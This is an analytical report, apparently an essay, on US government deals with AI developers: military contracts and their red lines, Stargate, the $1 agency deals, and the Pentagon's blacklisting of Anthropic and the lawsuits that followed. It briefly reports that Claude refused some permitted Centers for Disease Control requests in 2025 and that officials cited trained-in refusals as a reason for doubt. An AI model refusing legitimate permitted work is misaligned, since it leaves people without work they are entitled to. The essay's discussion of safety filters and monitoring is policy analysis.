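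OpenAI published part of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which lists three "red lines": the models may not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons or to make high-stakes automated decisions, such as in a "social credit" system. The contract is less absolute. It allows the Pentagon to use the models "for all lawful purposes" and forbids them to independently direct autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

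OpenAI says the contract fixes the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing, so the Pentagon can't loosen the limits by changing its own rules. The published extract only partly supports this. The passage on testing autonomous weapons cites the Pentagon directive by date, but the sentence on human control refers to law and policy without a date. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, told The Intercept in March that OpenAI might know its red lines "are fake", or might understand the contract differently from the Pentagon. OpenAI added tighter language on surveillance a few days after signing.

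The company relies more on technology than on wording. It runs the models on its own cloud systems and controls the "safety stack", the filters and monitoring software that can detect or block forbidden requests. It does not install models on drones or other equipment, and it assigns engineers with security clearances to the project. These measures guard against a model flying an armed drone, but they offer less protection against a model picking targets from a data centre, which needs no software on the weapon. Under the contract, the engineers also help military staff use the system, and they can work at combatant commands, the headquarters that run American wars.

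The Pentagon also wanted the models to refuse fewer requests. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the language, but even on that account the Pentagon asked for it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then told reporters to disregard the confirmation. The Intercept, which published the story, is suing OpenAI over copyright.

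Google kept less control. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* summarises a report by The Information, a technology news site that cited a person familiar with the deal. The deal lets the Pentagon use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". The contract includes a statement that the system "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI says this wording has no legal force, because using a product in a way its maker did not intend does not breach a contract. Google also gave up any right to veto lawful operational decisions and agreed to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

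The table sets these terms beside Anthropic's earlier ones.

| Company | Limits on use | Power to enforce them | Who controls the filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before 2026 | Bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Contract only; Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model | No filter could block a request; Anthropic could not see the monitoring scores |
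| OpenAI | Three red lines, tied in the contract to existing law and policy | Can monitor use and end the contract after a breach | OpenAI |
| Google | A statement of what the system is "not intended for" | No veto over lawful operations | Google, but it adjusts them at the government's request |
| xAI | None published | Unknown | Unknown |
| The other five | None published | Unknown | Unknown |

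OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier classified deal, including Anthropic's. The court record supports this claim on technical control, since Anthropic had no means of detecting a violation. But Anthropic's terms were worded more strongly, because they banned two uses even where the law allowed them. A contract with both the technical controls and the bans would have been best, but the Pentagon has not announced one.

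OpenAI's right to end the contract would be hard to use. The company would have to notice a breach on a classified network, prove that the use was unlawful, and then drop a customer that had just blacklisted a competitor over the same issues.

The Pentagon has also made itself harder to bargain with. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, said in September that about 90% of the classified work once done with Anthropic's models had moved to other suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said relying on one model had been a mistake. Using several suppliers is sensible because the best model changes every few months, but it also lets the Pentagon turn to whichever company sets the fewest conditions.

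### Conviction or advantage?

The companies may have changed their minds about military work, or they may have wanted money and a friendly government. For most of this period, both motives would have led to the same policies, so the policy changes alone are not enough to tell the motives apart.

Direct revenue so far explains little of the companies' move into military work. OpenAI said in June 2025 that its revenue was running at about $10 billion a year. The full $200 million, spread over two years, would have added about 1% to that, and the $2 million on record equals about 0.02% of it. Public databases may miss payments for classified work, and the companies may have been hoping for bigger contracts later. Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, puts the Pentagon's spending on new technologies in the tens of billions of dollars.

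Political protection fits the timing better. Google dropped its pledge two weeks after President Trump took office. OpenAI signed its classified deal, which Altman admitted was "definitely rushed", on the day of the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic. OpenAI said it signed partly to "de-escalate things" between the Pentagon and the AI companies, which is openly a reason about relations with the government. But it also asked the Pentagon to offer its competitors the same terms and opposed the blacklisting of Anthropic, which a company interested only in its own advantage would not have needed to do.

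Anthropic's conduct is the best evidence of conviction. The company wanted military work, gave up most of its restrictions to get it, and then accepted a serious risk to its business to keep the last two. Neither greed nor fear explains that very well. No other developer has publicly turned down the Pentagon's terms, so there is no comparable evidence of what the others believe.

The race argument does not explain the companies' motives well here. OpenAI dropped its military ban eleven months before it cited competition with China in the Anduril announcement, which suggests that it used the argument to justify a course it had already chosen. The belief that democracies must lead in AI is a good reason to supply the American military, but it does not explain why Google should alter its safety filters on request, or why a ban on mass surveillance of Americans would help China.

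A principled case for those terms would have to rest on the idea that elected governments should set the limits on military AI and companies should follow them. OpenAI makes a similar appeal when it calls for "deep collaboration between AI efforts and the democratic process". But in July 2026, two months after the eight agreements, Warren was still asking the Pentagon to show Congress what was in them.

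## Stargate and one-dollar government deals

The US government has often praised the frontier developers, but it has given them little direct financial help and very little legal protection. State endorsement is public backing, such as a White House ceremony or a government-wide purchasing deal. It may impress customers and investors, but a state regulator can ignore it. A subsidy gives a company money or takes over some of its financial risk. Legal protection limits what others can make the company do, for example by blocking lawsuits or state regulation.

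### The White House launch of Stargate

On January 21, 2025, the day after his inauguration, President Trump announced Stargate, a plan to build $500 billion worth of data centres and other infrastructure for OpenAI. Altman joined him at the White House with Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese investment group SoftBank, and Larry Ellison, chairman of the software company Oracle (Nolan, *What is the 'Stargate' AI project?*, 2025). According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), the partners would spend the money over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately, and would "secure American leadership in AI".

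Stargate was privately funded. SoftBank's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) names the first investors as SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment fund from the United Arab Emirates. Two of the four, SoftBank and MGX, were foreign, although the project was meant to secure American leadership.

The government announced no spending of its own. Trump offered to use emergency declarations to help with power supplies, and in July 2025 he ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres, which also helped OpenAI's competitors. Altman told Trump at the launch that "we wouldn't be able to do this without you", but builders had started work on the first site, in Abilene, Texas, while Biden was president. S&P Global's *SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX commit to $100B for Stargate AI infrastructure* (2025) suggests that OpenAI timed the announcement for political publicity.

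By late 2026 the partners had built part of what they promised. OpenAI was using some of the Abilene campus by September 2025, and in August 2026 the campus still led active data-centre construction in Texas, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion*. Construction was well under way at a second Texas campus, Stargate Frontier, and at a site in New Mexico. Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* that OpenAI had also leased a campus planned for 10 gigawatts.

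OpenAI owns little of this. Vantage Data Centers is building Frontier, SoftBank's energy company is the landlord of the 10-gigawatt campus, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* lists Oracle as the owner of the chips at the New Mexico site. These companies must raise enormous sums, and their lenders need to believe that OpenAI will pay its bills for many years.

The project remained subject to state law after its White House launch. In autumn 2026, Texas stopped issuing permits for data-centre gas plants for two months. Thomas (2026), in *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*, reports that Frontier's power supplier received its new permit only in November. Its earlier permit had covered less than half of what the campus needs. The state's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had campaigned on pausing all data-centre permits until new guardrails were in place.

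### The "backstop" dispute

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps government to help finance its chips. She spoke of a federal "backstop", a guarantee that would make borrowing cheaper and let the company borrow more.

A federal loan guarantee is a subsidy from the day the government signs it, even if the government never pays out. If a developer borrows $10 billion and the guarantee lowers its interest rate from 8% to 6%, the developer saves $200 million a year, while taxpayers carry the risk of a default.

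Friar wrote within hours that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had muddied her point. Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, replied the next day that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". Altman said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, though it had discussed guarantees for American chip factories. He added that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions.

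OpenAI's earlier requests make this denial less convincing. In its March 2025 submission, the company had asked for loans and government guarantees. In late October, nine days before Friar spoke, it had asked the White House for another subsidy, the extension of a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. The White House had not ruled out guarantees. In his July order on permits, Trump had told the Commerce Department to set up financial support for large data-centre projects and named loan guarantees as one option.

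Sacks refused a bailout on the grounds that America had at least five major frontier developers, and if one failed, others would take its place. He treated the AI industry as vital to the nation but each company in it as expendable. A government with a national champion sees that company as irreplaceable. Intel, for example, had no obvious American replacement when Washington took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker in August 2025.

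His reasoning does not cover a crash that hits several developers at once. They buy the same chips and depend on many of the same investors, so they could fail together. The government would then have no healthy competitor to turn to, and the companies could cite the race with China as a reason to rescue them.

### What $1 gave up

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates purchases for the whole federal government. In August 2025 GSA (2025) announced that any federal agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of ChatGPT, for $1 for a year. The deal was one of the first for AI in a purchasing programme called OneGov. Six days later Anthropic matched the price and extended its offer to Congress and the courts. Google and xAI then offered lower prices.

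| Company | Price per agency in 2025 | Original term | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 | One year | 50% off usage-based prices for 27 months from October 2026 |
| Anthropic | $1 | One year | Extended to October 2026, then 40% off usage-based prices |
| Google | $0.47 | One year | Extended twice, now to February 28, 2027 |
| xAI | $0.42 | 18 months | Original deal runs until March 2027 |

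Officials and companies often justified these deals by citing the AI race. A GSA official announcing the xAI deal cited Trump's promise that America would "win the global AI race". Amodei said cheap access to Claude would help "maintain our competitive advantage", as quoted in Washington Technology's *GSA and Anthropic ink deal for Claude AI across all government branches* (2025).

Before the $1 deal, ChatGPT Enterprise cost the government $191 per user per year, a GSA spokesperson said in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had over a million users in federal, state and local government. If all of them had been federal workers on the $1 deal, OpenAI would have given up about $191 million a year, roughly 2% of its annual revenue in mid-2025. The real loss was probably much smaller, because the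 million includes state and local staff, and agencies would have bought fewer subscriptions at full price.

GSA itself gave a far higher estimate in September 2026, saying that its AI deals with all suppliers had saved about $1.4 billion and reached roughly 3.5 million employees. That is about $400 per employee, more than twice the old price of ChatGPT Enterprise. The estimate is believable only if agencies would otherwise have bought expensive AI subscriptions for nearly all of them.

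At these prices, the companies were subsidising the government, whereas under the Pentagon awards of the same summer the government was to pay for work.

### What it may have bought

The companies' most obvious gain is that federal workers get used to their products. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government procurement at George Washington University, argues that workers build their projects and routines around one tool and then find it painful to switch. In FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), she predicts that agencies' bargaining power "will not survive renewal". Federal purchasing rules already include a warning about "buying-in", in which a supplier bids below cost and hopes to recover the money later.

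The renewals have not been as harsh as she feared. OpenAI's new deal has no minimum purchase, and its discount lasts until the end of 2028. *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reports that Google was still charging 47 cents after its rivals had raised their prices. Competition among four suppliers has apparently protected agencies better than the original contracts did.

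But under usage-based pricing, agencies now pay for tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes, so the bill rises with every task. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, cites analysts who warn that these costs are hard to predict and that a few heavy users can account for much of the total. An agency that encouraged all its staff to use a $1 product may find it hard to get them to stop.

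The deals could also lead agencies to buy more secure products. When OpenAI signed its $1 deal, it did not have FedRAMP authorisation, the government's standard security approval for cloud services. The deals did not grant this approval, but a million government users gave OpenAI a strong reason to obtain it and agencies a reason to want it. By September 2026, OpenAI's renewed agreement covered models in FedRAMP-authorised systems. xAI's deal explicitly offered agencies an upgrade from the 42-cent version to paid subscriptions built to federal security standards.

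A company can also tell a hospital or a bank that the federal government uses its product. PYMNTS, a payments news site, suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic might also gain political goodwill while debates over regulation continued. Neither benefit is easy to measure, and a government deal is weak evidence that a product is safe. GSA approved xAI's deal in September 2025, two months after the company's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public posts. FedScoop linked delays in the approval to controversies at xAI. GSA gave similar deals to four competing developers, so a customer could not use the deals to tell which developer was the most careful.

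### Complaints about competition and dependence

Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the US Air Force, runs Ask Sage, a small company that sells AI services to government. In August 2025 Ask Sage filed formal protests against the OpenAI and Anthropic deals. According to Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA's $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025), Ask Sage complained that the prices broke federal pricing rules, that the products lacked security approvals, and that agencies would become locked in. Chaillan had a commercial reason to object, but a small company cannot match a $1 price for long.

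The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog that hears contract disputes, dismissed Ask Sage's protest over the OpenAI deal in December 2025 without deciding whether the company's claims were true. OpenAI sold ChatGPT to agencies through a reseller called Carahsoft, and GSA had only changed the price list in Carahsoft's existing contract. *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025) explains that GAO does not generally review such changes. Ask Sage also sold through Carahsoft, which made it a supplier rather than a bidder, so it had no standing to argue that the change went beyond the original contract. GAO did not approve the price, but its decision left small suppliers that sell through resellers with little chance of challenging such a price there.

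GSA officials themselves worried about dependence. MeriTalk, a government technology publication, quotes them as wanting to avoid manufacturers' "creep" into agencies' infrastructure. GSA later drafted a contract clause to guarantee that agencies could move their work to another supplier. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, the same draft would stop AI companies from refusing lawful government uses. Civilian agencies would then have terms very similar to the Pentagon's "any lawful use" terms. A company that sought government customers for the prestige could therefore lose control over how they use its models.

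### Answering critics with the flag

Companies have seldom cited these deals to answer critics, and the two clearest cases involved critics in or close to the White House. When Musk, then advising Trump, wrote that Stargate's backers did not have the money, Altman replied that the project was "great for the country" and that he hoped Musk would put America first. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. Amodei responded with a statement on American AI leadership that listed the company's Pentagon award and its $1 deal.

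In August 2026, an OpenAI spokesperson came close to using a government deal to answer critics, telling FedScoop that OneGov had "laid a foundation for secure, responsible AI adoption". But FedScoop had asked about the expiring discounts and the programme's future, not about whether OpenAI's models were safe.

The deals would be a weak answer to most safety campaigners, such as those who want outside testing of frontier models, because a discount on office software gives no information about the models' dangers. Legal protection would be far more useful to the companies, but the government's record on it is mixed. Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025, while Bessent refused in September 2026 to give the companies a "liability shield".

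The endorsement did not protect Anthropic from the government that gave it. In February 2026, four months after Amodei's statement, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and GSA publicly supported him. In October GSA signed a new discount deal with Anthropic.

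## Anthropic's blacklisting and the conditions of government favour

In autumn 2025 Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance, a Pentagon award worth up to $200 million and a deal to supply its model Claude to all three branches of the federal government. By early March 2026 the Pentagon had formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, after Anthropic refused to give up two limits on how the military could use Claude.

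### The charge of regulatory capture

The first public quarrel was about regulation. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who then led its policy work, had published an essay arguing that advanced AI ought to inspire fear. On October 14, 2025, Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

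Amodei replied a week later that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. That exemption is a good answer to the charge about start-ups. Sacks was right, though, that Anthropic was backing state rules while the White House was trying to stop them.

Anthropic kept its government business after the attack, so an AI company could evidently annoy the White House about regulation and still sell to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later found that the Pentagon had identified no supply-chain risk in Anthropic before March 2, 2026.

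### Two refusals and an ultimatum

That autumn, the Pentagon was discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. It told Anthropic to replace Claude's usage limits with a clause allowing "all lawful uses", a demand that Hegseth extended to every AI supplier in his January memorandum. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the limits but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

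Amodei explained the two bans in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. He argued that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could be grave. He also worried that AI allows surveillance of Americans that existing law does not address, and that Claude might collect more information about them than its user intended.

The emails stayed polite, and Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. But both sides also argued in public. In January Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and in February he discussed the subject with The New York Times. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

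At a meeting with Amodei on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. Alternatively, he might force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits by invoking the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government make companies fill orders for national defence.

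These threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats Claude as too dangerous to buy and the other treats it as too important to do without. The judge in California later counted this inconsistency against the government. It is decent but not conclusive evidence, because a military that depends on a product has more reason than anyone to fear losing it.

Amodei refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

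At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on Truth Social. He ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X. Like Trump, he did not mention China. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would bar a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude for customer service.

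The paperwork came afterwards. In a four-page memorandum dated March 2, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and complained that the company had grown "increasingly hostile" in the press. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. On the morning of March 4, the day Anthropic received official notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

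### Two laws for excluding a supplier

Hegseth used two laws at once. The older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010, when Congress feared that attackers could reach military networks through the global supply chain. It lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those that run weapons or process intelligence. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers information technology more broadly, and the heads of other agencies can use it too.

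Both laws require a written finding that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Section 3252 covers only the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it, while § 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may do such things or "otherwise manipulate" a product.

According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, the government had never publicly designated a company under § 3252. It had publicly used the 2018 Act once, in 2025, against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with Russian ties, and only for intelligence contracts.

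Legal challenges under the 2018 Act go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, while challenges under § 3252 start in an ordinary trial court. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on March 9, one in Washington and one in San Francisco. The law firm Jones Walker notes that Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, was reviewing only the § 3252 letter.

### San Francisco: retaliation

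On March 26, Lin blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's order to contractors and the § 3252 designation. On August 27, she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim but rejected its argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

Her main finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. She relied heavily on what officials had written. Hegseth had accused the company of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael had cited its conduct in the press as one reason its risk level had risen. No one at the Pentagon had treated the usage limits as a security risk during the two years they had been in force, and officials first raised a designation after the dispute became public.

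The technical case against Anthropic largely failed in court. Michael had warned of "backdoors", but the company submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down Claude once the model is running on a Pentagon system. It can change Claude only by training a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before anyone uses it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, but argued that it could no longer trust Anthropic.

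Lin also found that the government should have heard Anthropic's side before blacklisting it, and that the company did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk in § 3252. At the hearing, the court asked the government's lawyer whether cancelling a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The lawyer declined to say yes or no.

Lin's ruling did not oblige the Pentagon to buy Claude. She wrote that it was free to choose its own AI supplier.

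### Washington: a supplier that said no

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On April 8 it refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military's AI supply during an active conflict. At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

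On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for excluding Claude. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into the model had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The Pentagon was also unsure that Claude would work when needed, because of a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use it in an overseas operation.

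Katsas found no First Amendment violation, because the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term and not for supporting AI regulation. He also found the procedure fair. The 2018 Act normally requires notice before an exclusion, but it lets an agency act first in urgent national security cases, and the Pentagon had afterwards given Anthropic a fair chance to object. Anthropic had argued that there could hardly be an emergency when Hegseth wanted it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months.

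The judges disagreed about the meaning of "manipulate", as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. The majority took the word to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, whether for good or bad reasons. On that reading, what matters is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, whom President George H. W. Bush appointed, dissented. She thought Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who subvert a system by deceiving its owner. She warned that the majority's definition makes a contractor a security risk if it is willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

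Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Henderson's reading seems more natural, because "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions, and a company that writes its limits into a contract is not deceiving anyone. But the text gives the majority some support. Congress put "maliciously" in front of only one item on the list and wrote "any person" where the older law says "an adversary".

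### Why the courts disagreed

The difference in wording explains part of the disagreement, because an American company is much harder to describe as an "adversary" than as "any person". The two courts also reviewed different measures. Lin had to judge a government-wide ban and a boycott by every military contractor, while the D.C. Circuit had to judge only whether the Pentagon could remove Claude from its own supply chain.

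But the courts read the same events differently. Katsas cited refused government tasks and the dispute over an overseas operation as reasons for doubt, while Lin had found little of concern in what appear to be the same incidents. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the dispute over the operation, an unnamed Anthropic executive had commented to a software supplier about Claude's use. Amodei told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that the company had no objection.

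The table shows where this left the four measures.

| Measure | Whom or what it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, February 27 | All federal agencies | Lin blocked it |
| Hegseth's post, February 27 | Every company doing business with the military | Lin blocked it |
| § 3252 designation, March 3 | National security systems | Lin struck it down |
| § 4713 designation, March 3 | The Pentagon's systems and contractors' work on them | The D.C. Circuit upheld it |

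On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive, which is a small sample for a forecast. Until the full court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

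### The case against a supplier's veto

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), a response to Lin's decision, Thayer accepted that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business". He objected to a company supplying technology the military depends on while reserving control over lawful uses of it. Commanders can't plan around software whose supplier may decide halfway through that its terms forbid the mission. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on "the deeply sobering prospect" of models shutting down and causing important operations to fail.

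This argument also explains why the Pentagon might want to do more than cancel its own contract. Claude reached the military largely through other companies, such as Palantir, so it could have stayed in their software after the Pentagon stopped dealing with Anthropic. A rule barring contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon would prevent that.

The evidence that Anthropic wanted a veto is thin, however. Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular military operation. Michael claimed that it had demanded an "approval role", and traced this to a December meeting where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon could call them in real time to request an exception to one of the bans. The Pentagon was right to reject that arrangement, because the military should not have to call a software company during an attack. But Anthropic was offering to loosen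 an existing ban, which would otherwise have stayed in place.

The fear of a sudden shutdown does not fit the Pentagon's later choices very well either. Anthropic could block requests to the Pentagon's version of Claude only through what it had trained into the model, whereas OpenAI kept control of its filters. A commander worried about software stopping mid-operation should be at least as worried about OpenAI. The important difference is that OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" clause, so the dispute was probably more about who decides what the military may do than about whether the software would work.

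Elected governments have a strong claim to make that decision. That claim is an excellent reason to buy from another company and a fair reason to keep Claude out of weapons software. It does not explain why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to stop using Claude, or why a military contractor could not use Claude for unrelated work.

### Agencies return for Mythos

Civilian agencies obeyed Trump's order quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of his post, and within a week the Treasury had removed it, Veterans Affairs had suspended access and Homeland Security was planning to block it at the firewall. Some of the uses at risk were routine. FedScoop reported that NASA was piloting a chatbot that ran on Claude to help staff at its Goddard centre edit documents and explain code.

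The military needed longer to remove Claude because, according to Scientific American, staff had to take out each integration separately. Claude had been the only large language model publicly known to be working in the Pentagon's classified systems, where it turned large amounts of raw information into readable intelligence. The Pentagon allowed 180 days for the removal and had moved most of the classified work off Claude by September.

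Meanwhile Anthropic had built a model that officials wanted. On April 7, less than two weeks after Lin's injunction, the company announced that it would give Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies. On April 17 Amodei met senior White House officials in talks that Anthropic called "productive and constructive". News reports cited in Lin's ruling said that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

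The National Security Agency is part of the Department of War, so if the reports were right, one part of the department was adopting Anthropic's most powerful model while another was defending the company's exclusion in court. The government gave Lin no evidence to explain why it would work with a company it considered an intolerable risk. One possible explanation is that a model for finding flaws in software raises fewer worries than one inside a weapons system, since nobody's life depends on it in battle.

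Anthropic was still restricting its models during this period. It kept Mythos from the general public. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, but with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Officials had been eager to work with Mythos even though Anthropic decided who could have it. Their objection in February was therefore to limits on the military's own lawful choices, and to an executive who defended those limits in public, rather than to safety limits in general.

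Civilian agencies also kept a way to buy Claude. Trump had promised that the government would "not do business with" Anthropic again, but in October, a month after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, GSA signed its new discount deal with the company.

### Lessons for other developers

Anthropic's possible losses went far beyond its Pentagon work. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about the blacklisting, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the $200 million ceiling on its two-year Pentagon award. Anthropic had reason to estimate high because it was asking the court for help. The government also pointed to reports from April and June that the company's revenue was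 growing. Lin gave those reports little weight because her injunction had stopped most of the measures by then.

A threat can also influence companies after a judge has blocked it. Lin had struck down Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic, but after the D.C. Circuit's decision, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that sells mostly to the Pentagon can replace Claude fairly cheaply, and may not want to risk losing its main customer over the outcome of an appeal.

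The two rulings suggest different lessons about how to disagree with the Pentagon. If Lin is right, Anthropic lost a contract because it kept its limits, but it was blacklisted because it talked about them publicly. Another developer would then be wise to negotiate and leave quietly, and voters would learn much less about what the military wants AI to do. If the D.C. Circuit is right, silence would not have helped Anthropic, because refusing the clause was enough to get it blacklisted.

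Any developer that can enforce a limit against the Pentagon's wishes now runs some risk of exclusion, even if it accepted the clause. On the majority's broad reading of "manipulate", OpenAI's filters might make the company a supply-chain risk if the Pentagon decided that they blocked too much. CCIA warns that the ruling could let the government use the 2018 Act to coerce suppliers in contract disputes.

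Anthropic's usefulness protected it better than government endorsement did. Its clearance, Pentagon award and $1 deal did not prevent the blacklisting, nor did Amodei's long record of warning about China and supporting chip controls, but Mythos brought officials back within weeks. Few companies could copy this, and a start-up that depended on one defence contract would probably have signed. Anthropic had a model that agencies badly wanted, lawyers who could fight in two courts at once and large revenue from private customers. It also gained consumers and won support from employees at rival companies.

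The Council on Foreign Relations used the race with China as an argument against the government. It argued that a country relying on private companies to lead the world in technology needs others to trust that those companies are free from government influence. A foreign bank choosing between American and Chinese models may well prefer a supplier whose government cannot dictate its terms, and Hegseth's threat to take Claude without its limits made it harder for American companies to promise that independence.

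## Do defence contracts protect a company from activists? The record of arms makers

A contract might still protect a company from activists, although Anthropic's contracts did not protect it from the government. Arms makers offer the best test, because campaigners have been trying to change them since the Vietnam War. The arms makers' record suggests that defence work protects a company well only when it makes up most of the business, but for most AI developers it is a tiny part.

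### Why an arms maker might be hard to move

A boycott threatens to take away a company's customers, but a missile maker sells to governments. Lockheed Martin gets nearly three-quarters of its sales from the US government and most of the rest from foreign ones, so it has hardly any consumer brand to damage.

Secrecy also helps protect arms makers, because campaigners can't easily publicise a programme whose purpose or price is classified. Their staff are less likely to object, too, since engineers who dislike weapons mostly work elsewhere.

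Police protect any company's premises, but a government may treat an attack on an arms factory as a threat to national security. American courts also shield contractors from some lawsuits. Since the Supreme Court decided *Boyle v. United Technologies* in 1988, companies that build military equipment to precise government specifications have usually escaped liability for design flaws.

Dependence on government is also a weakness, though. If activists can persuade the one customer that matters, they don't need to persuade anyone else.

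### Five campaigns

| Target | Demand | Main tactics | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Chemical | Stop making napalm | Protests against campus recruiters, boycott | 1966–1969 | Dow lost the contract to a lower bidder |
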